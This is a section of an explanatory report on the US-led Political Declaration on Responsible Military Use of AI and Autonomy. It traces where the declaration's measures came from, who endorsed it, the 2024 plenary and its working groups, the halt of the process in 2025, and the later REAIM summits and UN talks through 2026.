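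Six of the ten measures therefore follow the Pentagon's principles closely. Two more resemble other Pentagon policies. Measure C resembles the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09, and Steene and Jenks link Measure B to the department's directive on its law of war programme. Measure A tells armed forces to adopt the list. Measure G, on training, overlaps with "Traceable", under which personnel should have "an appropriate understanding of the technology". The measure's reference to automation bias, added in November, has no counterpart in the five principles. Horowitz and Scharre had warned about that bias in 2021, but so had many other researchers, so the addition is weak evidence of the pair's influence.

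American officials openly linked the Declaration to existing Pentagon policy. Sasha Baker, then a senior Pentagon policy official and Horowitz's boss, told the U.S. Air Force news service that the Declaration "builds on" the department's ethical principles and its policies on autonomous weapons. In 2023 remarks that the Air Force also carried, Horowitz said that NATO's principles were very similar to the Pentagon's and that this was "not an accident". He attributed the similarity to common values and presented the Declaration as another example of American leadership. The texts support the officials' account, though officials have an interest in crediting their own department.

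The July 2022 pledge by France, Britain and the United States is a closer source for the nuclear clause than any of the articles. It came four months before Kahn published her proposal. Horowitz and Scharre had suggested human control of launch decisions a year and a half before the pledge, but by February 2023 the State Department could copy what the government had already promised.

The Pentagon's principles were instructions to a single department, so they do not explain why the United States asked other countries to adopt them. Horowitz and Scharre had treated the principles as an early example of a state promoting norms abroad, and had proposed a joint statement of principles as a way to build confidence. The United States did something close to this two years later, when Horowitz was in a position to argue for it himself, even if nobody at the Pentagon had read his articles. But NATO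 had adopted its own list in 2021, so officials also had a recent example of allies agreeing on such principles, and some of them would have thought of inviting more countries to join without academic help.

Most of what the measures say comes from the Pentagon's principles and directives, with some editing towards NATO's language. Horowitz's publications are a more plausible source for the declaration's purpose as a voluntary statement, open to other states and followed by regular talks, though the clearest precedent is the report he wrote for CNAS. His articles with Kahn make the same general case for cooperation and dialogue, but nothing in the wording of the ten measures points to them in particular.

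### Writing since 2025

After Horowitz returned to Penn, Perry World House worked with the research organisation RAND on a collection of essays about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a broad range of tasks. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes an essay by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on how an AI arms race could motivate governments to regulate it. Horowitz was one of the series editors.

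Perry World House held a conference on AI governance on 6 and 7 October 2025. In the conference report, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, Henry and Shattuck present the Declaration as evidence of the institute's impact and write that it "emerged out of conversations" from the institute's research. This is a looser claim than Horowitz's remark about an article. For this they cite only the Declaration itself, which does not mention Perry World House. Shattuck works at Perry World House and Henry is a doctoral student at Penn, so the claim is the institute's own account of its influence.

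Their advice on future agreements is hard to reconcile with that pride in the Declaration. Henry and Shattuck report that cooperation should be "narrow, concrete, and empirically testable", and that states should set measurable standards for specific systems rather than try to cover all AI. The Declaration is broad and sets no measurable standards. In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre had raised the possibility that a broad code would use up the momentum for anything more specific, though one could defend the Declaration as the general statement that has to come first.

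The conference produced several narrower ideas. States could keep AI out of nuclear command and control, promise not to attack each other's AI infrastructure in peacetime, and agree on categories for reporting accidents, so that militaries could learn from each other's near misses without revealing secrets. Allies could also set up permanent programmes to test systems together, much as they hold joint exercises, which would make the "rigorous" testing in Measure I more specific. The participants were less sure about whom to include, and in a survey before the conference they split evenly on whether to combine talks on military AI with talks on the safety of civilian AI.

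In his 2026 article, Horowitz credits the Declaration with having "started the process" of creating shared norms. He again proposes an autonomous incidents agreement, as he did five years earlier in his report with Scharre. It could build on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea, and he expects it to work best in peacetime, when governments have more reason to tell each other what they are deploying. He still wants nuclear powers to agree on human control of launch decisions.

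Horowitz acknowledges that the states whose signatures would reduce the danger most have the least reason to sign. They fear losing their nuclear forces or their leaders in a surprise attack, so they want a system that retaliates automatically. Secrecy is another obstacle, since information that makes a rival's AI safer may also make it more effective. He suggests looking for an AI equivalent of permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Sharing such a lock makes an adversary's weapons safer without making them more powerful, but he admits that it is unclear how this could work for AI.

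## Endorsements, the 2024 plenary and the halt in 2025

A government only has to state its support publicly to endorse the Declaration. The text is non-binding, so the country's parliament does not need to ratify it.

### Who joined and who stayed out

| Date | Endorsing states | Includes the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 32 | Yes |
| 13 November 2023 | 46 | Yes |
| 22 November 2023 | 47 | Probably |
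| 9 January 2024 | 51 | Yes |
| Mid-March 2024 | 53 | Yes |
| 20 March 2024 | 54 | Yes |
| November 2024 | 58 | Probably |

Published totals differ mainly because some leave out the United States. Steene and Jenks write that Harris announced 32 states, which is the United States plus the 31 others in most accounts of her speech. Fox Business' *US initiative for 'responsible' military use of AI picks up support* reported that 45 foreign governments had joined by the middle of the month. A few days later, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) gave a total of 47 states, so one more government had probably joined. When an interviewer at CSIS mentioned 47 other countries in January, Horowitz told him the total had reached 51, including the United States.

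In Breaking Defense's *40-plus countries convening next week to thrash out ‘responsible AI’* (2024), a State Department official put the total at 53 just before the March plenary. One more government joined at the meeting, according to *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI in the Military* (2024) from CISSM, the University of Maryland centre for international security studies that co-hosted the plenary. The usual figure for November 2024 is 58. If that is right, only four governments joined in the eight months after the plenary, compared with 22 in the five months before it, so growth had slowed sharply while the Biden administration was still in office.

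The early supporters included several countries with strong AI industries. Amber Wang of the *South China Morning Post* listed Britain, France, Japan and South Korea among them in November 2023, and noted China's absence. By March 2024 the group also included Turkey, Hungary, Singapore, New Zealand, Liberia, Libya, Malawi and San Marino. Breaking Defense named China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and India as the main absentees, along with most Arab and Muslim-majority countries.

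Israel joined late, but the exact date is unclear. Copies of a Fox News story from the week of the plenary still list it among the countries that had not joined. If they are correct, Israel joined at the plenary or afterwards.

Mark Montgomery, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, told Fox News that the State Department's effort was commendable. But he called the group a "hodgepodge of nations" and said the countries whose military AI "should worry us the most are not present". He expected participants at the meeting to share information but not make policy.

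Horowitz had given a partial answer at CSIS two months earlier, when he said the list was "not just the usual suspects". He hoped every country would join, including Russia and China, because no military wants a system that behaves unpredictably. He also welcomed Biden and Xi's agreement in November 2023 to resume military talks and to discuss AI safety.

Montgomery was right that such a group can do little about encounters between rival forces. But a wide membership is useful for countries that have not yet bought much military AI. The State Department official hoped they could "get ahead of the issue" by adopting sensible policies before spending the money. Ukraine, which was fighting a major war and already experimenting with AI-guided attack drones, had also endorsed the Declaration.

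### The plenary in College Park

The State Department had promised a meeting in the first quarter of 2024. In January, Horowitz gave the timing as the first half of the year instead, and officials did not explain the apparent delay to DefenseScoop for its article *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new ‘responsible AI’ declaration*. The meeting took place on 19 and 20 March, within the original deadline.

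CISSM counted 161 representatives from 60 countries, some attending online. Forty-six were endorsing states, including the United States, and 14 were observers that had not endorsed the text, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push*. Eight of the 54 endorsing states therefore did not take part. The delegates were military officers and civilians, some from science and technology agencies. The State Department official thought the invitation itself was useful because each government had to work out which of its agencies should attend.

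The sessions were closed, but CISSM later published an account of them. Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, opened the first day, and Madeline Mortelmans, an acting assistant secretary of defense, gave the keynote on the second. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described how they were turning the measures into national policy. Much of the agenda came from the Pentagon, whose staff demonstrated the Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of online materials that helps officials apply the department's ethical principles to projects. The Pentagon had made the toolkit public the previous November, so delegates could use it at home. Its chief architect, Matthew Kuan Johnson, said afterwards that allied countries had given "incredibly positive feedback".

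Delegates returned several times to unintended bias, the subject of Measure D. Biased systems may treat people unfairly, and in military use they may also mistake a civilian for a combatant. Congressman Ted Lieu pointed out that the most advanced models are black boxes even to the people who build them. This limits what Measure F can achieve, because an auditor with every document about a model's training may still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer.

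The endorsing states divided nine of the ten measures among three working groups:

| Working group | Led by | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | H (defined uses), I (testing), J (safeguards) |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | E (care), F (auditing), G (training) |
| Oversight | Austria | B (law), C (senior oversight), D (bias) |

Measure A, which is that armed forces should adopt the list, had no group of its own. The United States took the most technical subjects, where Mortelmans said it had a "comparative advantage". Austria was a more surprising leader, since it had introduced a UN resolution on autonomous weapons a few months earlier and later proposed treaty negotiations. Its role is good evidence that a government could work on the Declaration and still campaign for binding rules.

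American officials wanted a plenary every year, with endorsing states taking turns as host. Between plenaries, smaller groups of countries would hold workshops, exchanges and wargames. These groups would report to the next plenary, where states would record the lessons and set the next year's agenda. The second plenary was due in 2025, but governments had not yet chosen a location.

Mortelmans told Breaking Defense it was important that the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper", but none of the three working groups appears to have published a report or any guidelines. They may have written papers for their own members, since Stewart saw it as an advantage that the talks were private and governments could discuss their difficulties without companies or campaigners in the room. Horowitz and Kahn later referred to capacity-building "previously done" under the Declaration, meaning help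 for other countries to develop the necessary skills and policies, but gave no examples. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any army changed how it tests or buys AI because of the working groups.

### A halted process and a standing endorsement

Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, published just before that summit in February 2026, reports that the Declaration's process stopped with the change of administration in 2025. It gives no exact date and cites no official announcement. Horowitz and Kahn's use of the past tense that same month supports this account, as does the lack of any sign that the second plenary took place.

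Although the meetings have stopped, no government, including the United States, is known to have withdrawn its endorsement. On paper, the United States is still committed to the ten measures and to continuing discussions with the other endorsing states. The halt is hard to reconcile with the second commitment, but the declaration sets no schedule for the discussions, so Washington could say it has only paused them.

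The other endorsing states could have met without the United States. The declaration does not reserve the role of convenor for Washington, and the plan had been for other countries to host. None seems to have done so, which suggests that the process relied more on American staff and attention than its officials had hoped.

The Trump administration's public statements do not mention the Declaration, but they make the halt easier to understand. In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI that arranged a three-day meeting for informal discussion. It had supported an earlier resolution on military AI, but objected that this one risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over AI and American forces.

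That month, in the *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), American diplomats called efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive" and claimed that their country set "the global gold standard for responsible military use of AI". That phrase is very close to the Declaration's title, so the administration had not given up the idea of responsible use. Its objection to central control also does not apply to the Declaration, which is voluntary and originated in the United States.

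A better explanation is that the administration had little interest in persuading other countries to adopt shared norms. Its military AI strategy of January 2026 called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", and mentioned responsible AI only in a subtitle. Just Security concluded that the administration did not want to build international norms or to help others apply the existing ones. The working groups had been set up to provide that help.

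In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *Fact Sheet* describes orders to adopt AI faster, buy advanced models from several suppliers, and ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable or alter a system that troops depend on. The memorandum replaced a Biden-era one that the White House said had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

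But the new memorandum requires AI systems to be robust, steerable and controllable, with clear lines of accountability. These requirements overlap with the Declaration's measures on testing, safeguards and senior oversight. The memorandum also orders the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomy in weapon systems. That update could affect American practice more than the loss of the plenaries, because the directive contains the senior reviews that Steene and Jenks gave as their example for Measure C. If the Pentagon loosened those reviews, the United States could still say it had "appropriate" oversight.

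### The REAIM summits without Washington

The United States had remained active in the REAIM summits while running the Declaration's process. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, it was among the more than 60 countries that endorsed the *Blueprint for Action*, a list of 20 actions. China refused, mainly because of a passage on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Yet two months later Xi joined Biden in affirming human control over such decisions, so China may have objected more to the setting or the wording than to the principle.

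Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, after a delay of some months. Neither the United States nor China endorsed its *Pathways to Action*, and both sent much smaller delegations than they had to Seoul. Horowitz and Kahn counted 35 endorsements the following week. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, reports that 40 of the 85 attending states had endorsed it by 26 February.

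Horowitz and Kahn attribute the fall mostly to uncertainty about the great powers. They think governments that are unsure of their relations with Washington are reluctant to sign principles it may oppose. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the summit, gave Victoria Waldersee of Reuters another explanation: some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The two explanations are compatible. Canada, Germany, France, Britain and Ukraine signed even though they also depend on the United States, so American disapproval can't have been decisive for everyone.

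The new REAIM *Pathways to Action* is more concrete than the Declaration in several places. In it, states encourage each other to name a national official for responsible military AI and to keep audit trails with a way of reporting incidents. They also suggest sharing methods of legal review, holding joint tabletop exercises, and considering "crisis-communication arrangements" to reduce the risk of unintended escalation. The last idea is close to the hotline that Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2021, but China, Russia and the United States are not among the text's supporters.

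After the summit, Horowitz and Kahn argued that middle powers should continue the REAIM process and keep inviting the United States and China, without worrying about how much either takes part. The process already belonged to middle powers, since the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain had hosted the summits. Horowitz and Kahn also proposed that REAIM take over some of the Declaration's capacity-building work. They thought waiting for American policy to settle would be a mistake, because militaries are deploying AI now, with few policies and little chance to learn from one another.

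The proposal makes sense for training courses, model policies and exercises, which don't need a superpower to take part. Just Security likewise said REAIM could fill the gap on practical questions. But REAIM includes companies, academics and campaigners. Although some of its sessions are closed, officers may be less willing to discuss a failed test there than in a meeting of governments.

REAIM also has no permanent institutions. An expert commission set up under the Dutch government had recommended a standing dialogue and a central network of experts, either of which could have continued the working groups' tasks. RSIS found neither in the A Coruña text and attributed their absence to the cost of maintaining new bodies. The summit ended with no host named for a fourth summit.

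### What the UN talks had produced by late 2026

The Netherlands and South Korea had meanwhile taken military AI to the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. A resolution in 2024 asked the secretary-general to gather governments' views. In his report the following August, he recommended a dedicated process open to all states. The resolution that the United States opposed in October 2025 provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, with no mandate to negotiate rules. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) described recent UN discussions as a new forum on the subject.

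Most governments want to move faster on autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 states supported a General Assembly resolution on these weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. At the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva the following month, seven countries proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument within two years.

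Endorsing states were on both sides of that argument. Austria and New Zealand were among the seven, while the United States and Israel opposed binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Russian objections to the rules of procedure also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday, following hours of dispute over a few words.

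The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant achievement. He said in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that the next two years should clarify which weapons humanitarian law already forbids and which ones states may regulate. Some observers and former military officials want states to consider a separate process that is not bound by the convention's consensus rule.

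In February, a Just Security article had predicted loud calls for a treaty through the General Assembly if the Geneva talks did not get a full negotiating mandate. It said governments were unlikely to then agree to a second formal process on military AI in general. A successful campaign for an autonomous weapons treaty could therefore leave less room at the UN for the wider subjects the Declaration covers, such as testing intelligence software and training the people who use it.
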